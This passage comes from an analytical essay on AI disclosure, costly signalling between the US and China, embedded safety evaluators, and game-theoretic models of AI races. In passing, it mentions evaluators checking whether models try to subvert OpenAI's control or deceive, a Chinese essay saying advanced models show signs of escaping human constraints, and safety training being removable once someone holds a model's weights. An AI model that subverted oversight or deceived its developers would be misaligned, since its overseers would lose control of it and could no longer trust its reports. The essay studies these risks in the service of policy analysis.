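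Redaction on this scale wasn't inevitable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that report concerned the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside companies, while the November assessment was about how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and why. Competitors would like to know that, so the evidence that would best correct a rival's misperception may also help the rival catch up.

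### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, each with a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers understand what goes on inside their models.

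Reporters quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, complaining that none of the assessors could read Slack, where employees talk to each other. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts it and isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

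Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme falls short of the pledge but is glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Under the publication rules he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

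That last right is valuable because it makes OpenAI's refusals harder to interpret. Suppose half of the points Apollo raises are damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm all of those, plus 30% of the harmless ones to protect trade secrets. A reader who hears of a refusal should think there is a 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or 77%, chance that it hides something damaging. If OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of the harmless points, the chance falls to 56%. As in the bluffing calculation, a reader learns less from a company's silence when the company more often has an innocent reason for it, such as protecting trade secrets.

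### An opposition that doesn't want the job

An evaluator with this kind of access resembles an opposition party because it sees some of what the leadership sees and can disagree in public. The company also knows that someone will check its claims, which may discourage exaggeration much as Schultz's restraining effect discourages bluffs.

An opposition party sits in the legislature whether or not the government likes it, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Brinsa notes that the company could decline individual requests for information. Apollo's pilot ends after four months. An evaluator that wants to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody mentions a return visit. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should reduce this problem, though developers will still choose their auditors.

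METR depends less on the AI companies than it might. It takes no payment from them, although they provide access and free use of their models, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donors who worry about AI may create a different bias if alarming findings impress them more than reassuring ones. METR has criticized its host, which suggests that it isn't staying silent out of politeness, but outsiders can't tell what a less welcome evaluator would have found.

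Evaluators also don't compete for power. In Schultz's argument, an opposition party that supports a government's threat gives up a chance to attack the government, so its support is informative. METR gives up no such chance when it agrees with Anthropic, because it will never run the company. It risks only its reputation for being right, though that may be enough to make it careful. It also has no reason to criticise policies it believes are sound, which opposition parties sometimes do.

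METR cannot punish anyone either. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Either intervention might lead to consequences, but only if legislators, investors or Anthropic itself acted. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for exposing a developer's claims than for punishing its broken promises. The lack of punishment is a serious gap if audience costs are what make signals believable.

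### Whose promise is it?

Even a perfectly credible developer can speak only for itself. When Britain's opposition backed the government over Fashoda, France learned about the one government that commanded the British army. But a foreign government reading METR's reports on Anthropic learns about only one of several American developers. It doesn't learn what the others are doing or what the Pentagon might do with their models. CSET observes that companies' motives may differ from those of the state where they are based, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good example.

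CSET's summary suggests that signals can be more powerful when companies and governments send them jointly. There has been one modest attempt at this. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its own commitments under the accord. The pledge leaves companies to negotiate access themselves. But a developer that openly abandoned the pledge would embarrass both itself and the White House, and the president's party faces voters.

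## Would disclosure inform a rival government or confuse it?

A government watching a foreign country's AI industry can misjudge three things: what the models can do (capability), how carefully companies test and guard them (safety practice), and what the other government would do with the most powerful systems if it got them first (intention). Premise 3 is that believable information corrects such mistakes. Company disclosures correct some of them much better than others.

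Public disclosures are most informative about safety practice, the main subject of safety frameworks and audits, but they also reveal some capabilities. *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Foreign officials could read about the model without having access to it.

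Disclosures reveal little about a government's intentions, since companies speak only for themselves. Even a company's claims about how a model behaves may not hold once a government has the weights. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A transparency report that says a model won't help design weapons therefore describes the version customers use, which may not be the version a government uses.

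How useful disclosure would be to a rival government depends on what that government fears. If Chinese officials worried mainly that an American company would lose control of a model, the company's safety documents would address that worry. If they worried that the United States would use AI to dominate China, the same documents would mostly be irrelevant.

### Why is restraint harder to show than resolve?

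Patell and Guest study the fear of domination. Some writers think advanced AI could give a country a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way on everything important indefinitely. Patell and Guest aren't certain this is possible, but fear of it might lead a rival to attack first. They ask how the United States could show *restraint*, that is, convince other states that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if it had such an advantage.

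They model the problem as a game between two states. State A is about to gain the advantage and sends a signal. State B then decides whether to attack. If B holds back, A gets the advantage and decides whether to use it against B. A may be restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating B, or aggressive, and B doesn't know which.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each side would lose 10 in a war, B would lose 100 if A dominated it, and an aggressive A would gain 50 from dominating B. A scraps a weapons programme to show that it is restrained, and loses 8 by doing so. A restrained A is willing to do this if it prevents a war in which it would lose 10. But an aggressive A will do it too, because it can then dominate B and finish with 50 − 8 = 42 instead of losing 10 in a war.

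Making the signal more expensive doesn't help, because an aggressive state A would pay any sunk cost that a restrained one would. A restrained A stops paying once the cost reaches 10, while an aggressive A would pay up to 60.

In a territorial dispute, a state that cares more about the territory will usually spend more to show it, so spending is evidence of resolve. But when states offer reassurance, the state that gains most from being trusted is the one its rival shouldn't trust. Yoder's general point that reassurance is harder to make credible applies especially strongly here, because a state could gain so much by deceiving its rival.

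Of the four kinds of costly signal, installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they make domination itself less rewarding. If A would lose 60 by dominating B, even an aggressive A does better by keeping its word. B then doesn't need to know whether A is aggressive, because A would keep its word either way.

A penalty of 60 has no obvious source, because voters may forgive a government that breaks a promise of restraint and gains from it. Other countries normally punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still damage America's reputation, though probably too little for that risk alone to make the promise credible.

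They identify two further difficulties. One is the *power shift problem*, in which a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may be too small once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. A country might hesitate to forfeit $100 billion now, but not if its economy had grown tenfold.

The *type shift problem* is that a restrained government may become aggressive, because its leaders change or because the prospect of so much power changes them. Suppose B is certain that A is restrained today but thinks A will turn aggressive with probability p before it gains the advantage. B then loses 100p on average if it holds back and 10 if it attacks, so it should hold back only if p is at most 10%. In general, the limit on p is the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated.

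The United States can elect a new president every four years, so a Chinese official could trust everyone now in the White House and still put p above 10%. Elections may make a leader's threats more credible, as Fearon argues, but they also make it harder for a country to promise how it will behave in ten years.

### Would full information be enough?

Suppose both states know that A is aggressive. Both prefer peace without domination, where each gets 0, to a war in which each loses 10. But if B agrees not to attack, A will later break the agreement to gain 50. B expects this, so it attacks, even though neither side has misjudged anything.

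This is the commitment problem. A decisive advantage would make it unusually severe, because a state that no longer feared retaliation would keep its earlier agreements only out of goodwill. Disclosure laws address ignorance but do not solve this problem.

Patell and Guest add that the two problems overlap. A public statement that informs a rival can also create an audience cost, so disclosure might help slightly with commitment.

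Most of Patell and Guest's proposals would change what a government can do or what it gains by doing it. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them if Washington attacked another state. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Patell and Guest call such measures speculative. Their more ordinary proposals include giving Congress a bigger say over first strikes and tightening oversight of secret weapons programmes.

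In a proposal closer to company disclosure, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a *model specification*, a document describing how a developer intends its models to behave. A rival would still not know whether soldiers used a version trained on different rules. Patell and Guest suggest public procedures for changing the specification, with monitoring and audits whenever officials remove those guarantees.

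To be completely reassured, B would need to know that the A systems it has heard of couldn't or wouldn't help A dominate it, and that A had no secret ones. Published tests can provide evidence about the systems B has heard of, but no number of reports on released models can prove that A has no hidden ones.

### When a little reassurance is enough

A rival is unlikely to be sure that it faces domination. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes reassurance much easier, because reassurance only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which attacking seems worthwhile.

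Suppose B gives each of these three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen. The chance of domination is then 12.5%, just above the 10% at which B would attack. A signal that lowered B's estimate for the last step from 50% to 35% would reduce the total to 8.75%, and B would hold back even without proof that A was harmless. If B also expected to catch up within a few years, A's promise would only have to last until then.

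This makes premise 3 more plausible, but company disclosures mostly provide evidence about the first two steps. If a frank report on a model's hacking skills convinced B that a decisive advantage was 70% likely to be possible, the total would return to 12.25%. B would have learned something true and become more willing to attack. A report of disappointing results would have the opposite effect.

Patell and Guest see a similar risk in some of their own proposals. New rules for secret AI weapons might reassure a rival about how the government would use them, or alert it that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs the risk, because a new rule is weak evidence that anyone has a weapon capable of deciding a war.

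### Who speaks for the United States?

The Chinese military researchers who treated DeepMind's achievements as American state power had reason to, even though DeepMind was a company based in London. Governments buy technology from companies, and Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the US military made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

A government can buy a company's model without adopting the company's promises. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a national security directive of 5 June that instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. An analyst in Beijing could therefore reasonably count an advance at Anthropic as an American advance without treating Anthropic's caution as evidence that Washington will be cautious.

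The history of Mythos shows how hard it is to tell caution from self-interest. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from ordinary customers in April, it gave selected companies and agencies access so that they could fix weaknesses in their own software. This looks like quite a good signal of restraint, since the company gave up sales and published its reasons. But Chatham House says that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The limits on ordinary customers would not do much to reassure an adversary's officials.

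Two months later, on 12 June, the US government banned anyone who wasn't an American national from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone the next day. On 26 June Anthropic said the government would allow a select group of American companies and agencies to have Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide.

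Chatham House blames the reversals on competing concerns in Washington, including anxiety about China's access to powerful models, uncertainty about what they can do, and distrust of the companies that make them. If this is right, Washington had no settled intention for a Chinese analyst to discover in June. More disclosure could have revealed the disagreement, but not how it would end. Nasser had the same difficulty reading the Israeli cabinet in May 1967.

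American policy remained hard to interpret in the autumn. President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", including in a September speech to the United Nations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, then warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new name, and on 4 October his government created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence.

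*Trump on superintelligence* (Jacques Thibodeau, 2026) reports that the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

As the table shows, these events could suggest either that Washington mainly fears accidents and misuse or that it mainly wants an advantage over China.

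| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | If it mainly fears accidents and misuse | If it mainly wants an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Asked companies to submit models for 30 days of voluntary safety testing before release | Officials want to find dangers early | Officials want to see useful capabilities early |
| 5 June | Told agencies to drop AI suppliers that restrict government use | Hard to explain | The military wants a free hand |
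| 12 June | Barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Fewer criminals and hostile states get a hacking tool | Americans keep the tool for themselves |
| 30 June | Lifted the restrictions | The safeguards satisfied officials | American companies need foreign customers |
| 4 October | Put the intelligence director in charge of a new AI force | AI is dangerous enough to need attention from security officials | AI is a contest between states |
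| 20 November | Announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" | Trump wants limits on both countries | Trump wants limits on China, and the announcement costs him little |

Only the directive of 5 June clearly favours one reading. An observer learns very little from an event that was about equally likely under both. Suppose an analyst thinks a government is equally likely to be fearful or seeking advantage. If a fearful government would impose a ban like that of 12 June 60% of the time and an advantage-seeking one 70% of the time, seeing the ban should raise the analyst's probability that the government is seeking advantage only from 50% to 54%.

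The analyst could be more confident that Washington could take a leading model off the market within about a day and that Anthropic would comply, because the ban had demonstrated both. But anyone who took the ban as a guide to American policy would have been wrong before the end of the month.

### Does public debate make the policy clearer?

In September several leaders of American AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Catherine Thorbecke notes in her Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), that his proposal to "pace the frontier" won rare agreement from Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

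Schultz's reasoning implies that agreement between competitors should be persuasive. But Amodei, Altman and Musk might all benefit from rules that make it harder for new companies to compete with them. Zhou Zhou (2026), in the newsletter article *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, interprets the American argument as a struggle for profit and for the power to define "safety". A reader who takes this view will learn little about how dangerous AI is from the three men's agreement.

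News of the debate reached China. On 8 September Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later a Chinese news site carried a report on it from Global Times, a state newspaper. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates that report into English. Thorbecke writes that China dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering".

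None of the people giving these warnings could decide American policy. Chatham House says a global pause, which Anthropic had again called for in June, was unacceptable to the Trump administration. The pending bills in Congress are better evidence of what may become law, but they don't show what the president will do next month. Public debate could help a foreign government see which policies have support and which might come later. But for a reader who wants to know the policy today, the debate adds what Finel and Lord called noise.

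### How Chinese writers have read American signals

Chinese writers have drawn different conclusions from what the United States does in public. Zhou Li's Chinese-language essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) cites foreign press reports that American forces used generative AI to pick targets in operations against Iran. The Pentagon had meanwhile labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Zhou Li concludes that the US government has deep internal contradictions over who controls AI.

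Three weeks later Mei Yang (2026), also writing in Chinese, saw Trump's renaming order and the new force as much more deliberate. *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"* treats them as signals that Washington is turning AI from a commercial industry into a project of national competition. Mei thinks the new name helps protect today's industry from fears about future systems, and notes that the force resembles the cross-departmental groups Beijing often uses to pursue its own priorities.

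The two authors may disagree partly because Zhou Li wrote before the renaming order. But not everyone who commented after it shared Mei's view. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that a new name does nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology sector. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to CNA's *China says it "respects" Trump's "super intelligence" switch from AI* (2026).

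Cai Cuihong of Fudan University deals with the noise in US policy by looking for what stays the same. In an interview quoted by her university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, she says that three successive US administrations have differed in emphasis but have all treated China as America's most important competitor in AI. This is a sensible way to read a country whose policy keeps shifting, but an analyst could miss a real change by mistaking a new offer of restraint for another difference in emphasis.

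All of these writers were interpreting government actions. There is very little public evidence of how Chinese officials read American companies' safety frameworks, system cards or transparency reports, which is the evidence premise 3 most needs. The research on DeepMind comes closest, but it covers how military researchers interpreted a famous achievement, not a safety document.

In an essay, Zhou Li uses published test scores to rank Chinese models against American ones, and says a Chinese model beat Mythos 5 on one test of cybersecurity reasoning. From results like this, Zhou Li infers that the gap between the two countries is still narrowing. So at least one Chinese writer uses public information about capability, though a win on a single test is weak evidence that two models are equally good overall. Published commentary may also differ from what China's intelligence services tell its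 leaders.

### What does China reveal?

China is more open than the United States about model weights. Zhou Li points out that three leading Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, have published the full weights of their latest models. An American laboratory can download and test these models, but a Chinese laboratory can't do this with Mythos 5. Such tests are better evidence of capability than any transparency report, because the reader doesn't have to trust the developer.

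Published weights reveal nothing about the models a company hasn't released or what the government plans to do with them. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that most experts think China is about six months behind the best American models, but that nobody has a completely reliable way to measure the gap.

China also publishes plans. Its latest five-year plan, released in March, mentions AI 52 times, and the government aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. VandeHei takes this as evidence that Chinese leaders care more about using AI widely than about being first to superintelligence. Such plans are somewhat credible even without a free press, because thousands of Chinese officials have to follow them and a false plan would mislead them too. But an economic plan is weak evidence about secret military work.

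Outsiders have less evidence of Chinese views on AI's dangers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, finds that the leaders of China's AI companies aren't writing the kind of long essays on risk that their American counterparts have published since 2024. In a February interview in China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should come first. The state-run newspaper added that his views weren't necessarily its own.

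On 16 November a more authoritative publication, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, printed Qing Yuan's Chinese-language essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

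The essay was a striking change of tone from September, when China's minister of state security publicly warned about AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare against China", which is a danger to the government more than to humanity. Thibodeau quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

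The essay suggests that a closed system can also send signals, perhaps with less noise than an open one. American senators and chief executives say alarming things about AI every week, but the editors of *Qiushi* are unlikely to print a warning about human survival without considering how readers will take it. An unusual statement in *Qiushi* may therefore deserve more attention than one in Congress.

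But a government can also choose its message carefully in order to mislead. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump, and a government that wanted the United States to slow down would have had a reason to publish it even if it wasn't afraid. China has no opposition party that could expose such a bluff. The essay also serves China's interests by blaming unnamed countries' export controls for the loss of trust between major powers. Thibodeau notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers think it expresses only the journal's own view.

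In the essay, Qing Yuan complains that countries have no common rules for reporting and disclosing flaws in AI software, and says that in 2026 the same flaws harmed companies in dozens of countries. Accepting common rules might be a more convincing signal from Beijing than the essay, because it would then have to report flaws in Chinese models too. Beijing would give something up by doing that, but the essay required no sacrifice.

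The meeting in Shenzhen also left China's commitments unclear. Thibodeau observes that China's official record of it is short and adds little to what the Americans said. If Beijing later ignored the "joint guardrails", it would be hard to prove what Xi had promised.

In September the two governments had also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. A government receiving a report through it wouldn't have to work out whether the statement was official. But Stan reports that the White House's announcement didn't say what would count as an incident. Until the two governments agree on a definition, neither can take the other's silence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

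## Does accurate knowledge of rivals make an AI race safer?

Two governments that know each other's strength can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. Competitors in a technology race must instead decide how much speed to give up for safety. A developer that learns it is a year ahead has time for more testing, while one that learns a rival has caught up may skip some. Premise 4, that less misperception makes competition over AI safer, is true only if accurate information calms competitors more than it alarms them.

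### A race in which information does harm

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

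A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.1 to the team, barely better than a disaster. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster under three assumptions about what they know.

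| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

In every row, risk is lowest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, because neither can then learn that it is weak or that the two are level, which would give it a special reason to take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". But real developers have a fair idea of how good their own models are, so the relevant effect of disclosure is that each team learns its rival's capability as well. This doubles the risk in the bottom row and reduces it in the top one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the reduction as an exception, which arises when enmity is low and capability matters little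 compared with risk-taking.

Making capabilities public is more dangerous when more teams compete. With the settings in the middle row, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 49% to 73% when all capabilities are public, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than if there were only two.

### Why do close rivals cut corners?

Suppose a leader and a follower both know that the gap between their capabilities is 0.45, and enmity is 0.9. The follower can overtake only if its safety level is more than 0.45 below the leader's.

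If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a level just under 0.35, for an expected payoff of almost 0.35. Letting the leader win would give it an expected payoff of only 0.08 (0.8 × 0.1), so it would try to overtake. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. When the leader's level is 0.5, the follower could win only with a level below 0.05, so it would expect less than the 0.05 (0.5 × 0.1) it gets by letting the leader win, and it gives up.

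In general, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and the capability gap divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.9, this gives:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0% |

When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses its safety level by dividing that capability by 1 plus enmity. With enmity at 0.9, a team with a capability of 1.33 would choose 1.33/1.9 = 0.7, leaving a 30% chance of disaster if it won. If both capabilities become public and the rival also has 1.33, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain. If the rival has only 0.4, the leader can take every precaution, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Publication makes this team safer only if its lead is larger than 0.63, and legislators who require disclosure can't know in advance how large a lead it will reveal.

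### How much does a small lead matter?

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between safety and performance and the definition of enmity, but allow for luck. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is *decisiveness*. When m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever the states do. As m grows without limit, the better performer's probability of winning approaches 1, its value in the earlier model.

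Each state weighs its chance of winning safely against the smaller payoff it gets if its rival wins safely. The result can be worked out by hand for two states that know they are exactly level. A small cut in safety, c, raises a state's chance of winning by m × c/4. Winning is better than losing by enmity × the safety level, but the cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of races the state would have won without it. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1.

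| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level of two equal states (enmity 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

So if luck matters enough, even rivals that know they are level will be careful, because cutting corners buys them too little.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three information cases as the earlier paper. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are level quickly become more careful. States that know only that they are weak keep taking risks for longer because they still fear their rival is stronger. The case in which states don't know even their own capability is never more dangerous than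 the private case.

The switching point depends on the assumptions about enmity and capability. At these settings, publicity does the most harm in races that are highly but not perfectly decisive, because the two risks converge at 49% as decisiveness grows without limit. In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

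They expect a race to become more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work and of how long it would take to build. The United States then spent heavily to build one quickly, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

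The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states choose lower safety levels, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version is probably closer to AI, where developers that are behind also train and release powerful models.

### Do democracies race more safely?

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more about avoiding a disaster than autocracies do, partly because democracies seem to take more care to avoid casualties in war. Under this assumption, races involving autocracies are more dangerous, whatever the competitors know about each other. A democracy also chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners and doesn't want to lose.

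If this is right, democracy makes a race safer because leaders have more to lose, and openness adds nothing to the effect. That is closer to Kant's explanation of the democratic peace than to the informational one. But the assumption comes from research on war, and a democratic government might be less careful about an AI accident that voters found hard to imagine.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases, one for each combination of public or private capabilities and a large or small gap.

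They use the missile gap as an example of private information making a race worse when one side is far ahead. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

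The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower had underestimated the Soviet programme and given little priority to speed. After the launch he sped up the American programme, which put a satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958. In this case, public knowledge that the two countries were close set off a race.

South Africa worked secretly on nuclear weapons from 1971, finished its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how much progress it had made and didn't respond by racing. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, by contrast, most countries openly accept that they are far behind the nuclear powers. Argentina and Brazil could build weapons but have chosen not to enter a race they would lose. North Korea did enter the race, which the paper attributes to unusually high enmity.

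These cases show what the model's mechanisms might look like in practice, but they don't test the model. A test would need a larger set of races, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a measure of the precautions each side took. The number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of how carefully it builds them. South Africa's secrecy may have mattered less than the fact that no neighbour was trying to build a bomb at the same time.

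The missile gap even offers some evidence that the truth would not have stopped the race. The Americans learned in 1961 that they were ahead, yet by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, but the Manhattan Project kept taking risks after it was clear that Germany would be defeated. Once a government has paid for a programme and built an organisation around it, accurate news about the rival may come too late to stop it.

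### Do competitors that are far behind give up?

In both race models, a large and visible gap makes a race safe because the follower stops trying to overtake. This is the main benefit of publishing capabilities in these models, so it matters whether real competitors also stop trying when they can see they are far behind.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The player who was furthest ahead at the end won a prize, but unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. Players could always see their opponent's choices and position.

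Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, but the effect was fairly weak and statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, seeing the rival play unsafe nearly doubled the odds of playing unsafe in the next round. These findings were exploratory, and the data didn't support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The experiment also had no condition with hidden information, so it can't show whether secrecy would have been safer.

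There are other reasons to doubt that followers give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Eoghan Stafford and others of a race that unfolds over time, in which a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI competition. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful system. A game is weak evidence about real governments, but Patell and Guest fear the same behaviour from a state that expects a rival to dominate it.

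### Can transparency help rivals slow down together?

In the 2013 and 2023 models, competitors choose their safety levels once. They can't make an agreement, check whether a rival is keeping it, or decide what to reveal. These omissions matter because several heads of American AI companies now say they would slow down if others did.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is a risk whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The firms may be able to keep to the pace of safety research, because each knows that if it went faster, the other would respond by racing.

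This threat is weaker if the firms see only each other's released models. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and a model stays secret for six months. A firm that cheats could then build up a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. If the danger is low, the firms race regardless of what they can see. If it is very high, they can hold back even when they learn of each other's models after a long delay. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough.

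Publishing progress on unreleased models can therefore make a race safer by reducing what firms gain from cheating, even when the rivals are equally advanced. It doesn't guarantee restraint, because in this model two firms that both expect a race may still race even when they can see each other's progress.

In the earlier model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm can stop for good but isn't sure that its rival would ever do the same. If the firms trust each other moderately, detecting a rival's stop more quickly can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Detection has to become faster still before stopping is again in each firm's interest.

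Publishing research would go further than publishing test results, because a rival that learns it is behind can also use the published methods to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three developers moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. With illustrative numbers, the transition takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. If all three published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the 69-month pace without a rule, because none could get ahead.

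Gan points out that real openness falls short of this, since companies publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest. Partial openness could be worse than full openness or full secrecy, because it might bring competitors close enough in capability to fear each other while leaving each with enough secrets to hope for a lead.

### How close are the rivals in late 2026?

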